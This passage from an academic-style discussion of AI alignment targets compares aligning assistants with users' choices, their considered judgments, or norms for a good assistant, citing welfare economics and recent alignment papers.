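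| Considered judgments | Asks whether the user endorses the pattern, and why | Shows the user the conflict and follows any conclusion they reach |
| Norms for a good assistant | Gives an answer as long as the task needs, and adjusts on request | Gives a sound answer, explains the alternatives and doesn't claim that one is best |

The first view is close to Bernheim and Rangel's. It spares the developer from judging what users ought to want, which is an advantage when the developer may profit from the judgment. But it offers no way to identify coherent preferences that are mistaken, induced or harmful, and no ranking where choices conflict. Sugden's opportunity criterion avoids the second problem by treating the opportunity to choose as valuable whether or not people's choices are consistent. For a chatbot, that would favor offering a choice of answers over guessing the best one.

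The second view gives priority to what people would want if they were better informed or had thought more carefully. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* defends a version of it against several objections, including the one about inner rational agents. The statistician Leonard Savage gave a well-known example of this kind of reflection. After finding that two of his own choices between gambles violated his theory of rational choice, he rewrote the gambles as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets, saw that only 11 of the tickets made a difference, and reversed one of his choices.

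Infante and colleagues don't object to Savage changing his mind, but they see no reason to think his way of resolving the conflict was the only correct one. Another person might rewrite the problem differently and reverse the other choice. Reflection is therefore most useful when it brings in new information or reveals a misunderstanding.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues defend the third view. They argue that most pairwise feedback records a judgment about whether a response meets a standard, such as following the instructions, rather than what the annotator personally wants. They propose aligning a general-purpose assistant with the ideal of a good assistant, which people would have to agree on. Such an assistant would still learn each user's preferences, but it would treat them as uncertain and leave hard choices to the user. It might also try to dissuade a user who wanted to harm someone in anger.

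*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) takes up this criticism and adds that models trained on preferences keep following a snapshot of those preferences while users and the world change. *Positive Alignment* (2026) likewise allows the standards for a role to sometimes override preferences.

The difficulty is deciding who sets the standards. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) shares the doubts about preferences but warns that people with harmful values could write those values into a negotiated standard. It proposes minimum standards that no system may violate, with room for different values beyond them, and accepts that these would rule out many preferences people actually have. Developers can also use standards as an excuse for ignoring users. For example, an assistant that shortens every answer because its developer considers brevity good practice is no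 longer personalized.

For matters of style, the three views are mostly compatible. Norms can require an explanation to be accurate and complete enough to use, but they rarely settle whether it should start with a formula or an example, so the user's choices can decide that. The views conflict more over the student who always wants full solutions. An assistant that follows choices would provide them, while one that follows considered judgments would ask whether the student wants to learn the method. Under the third view, the right response depends on the assistant's role. A tutor might offer a hint first, but an assistant helping an accountant with the same calculation should just give the answer.
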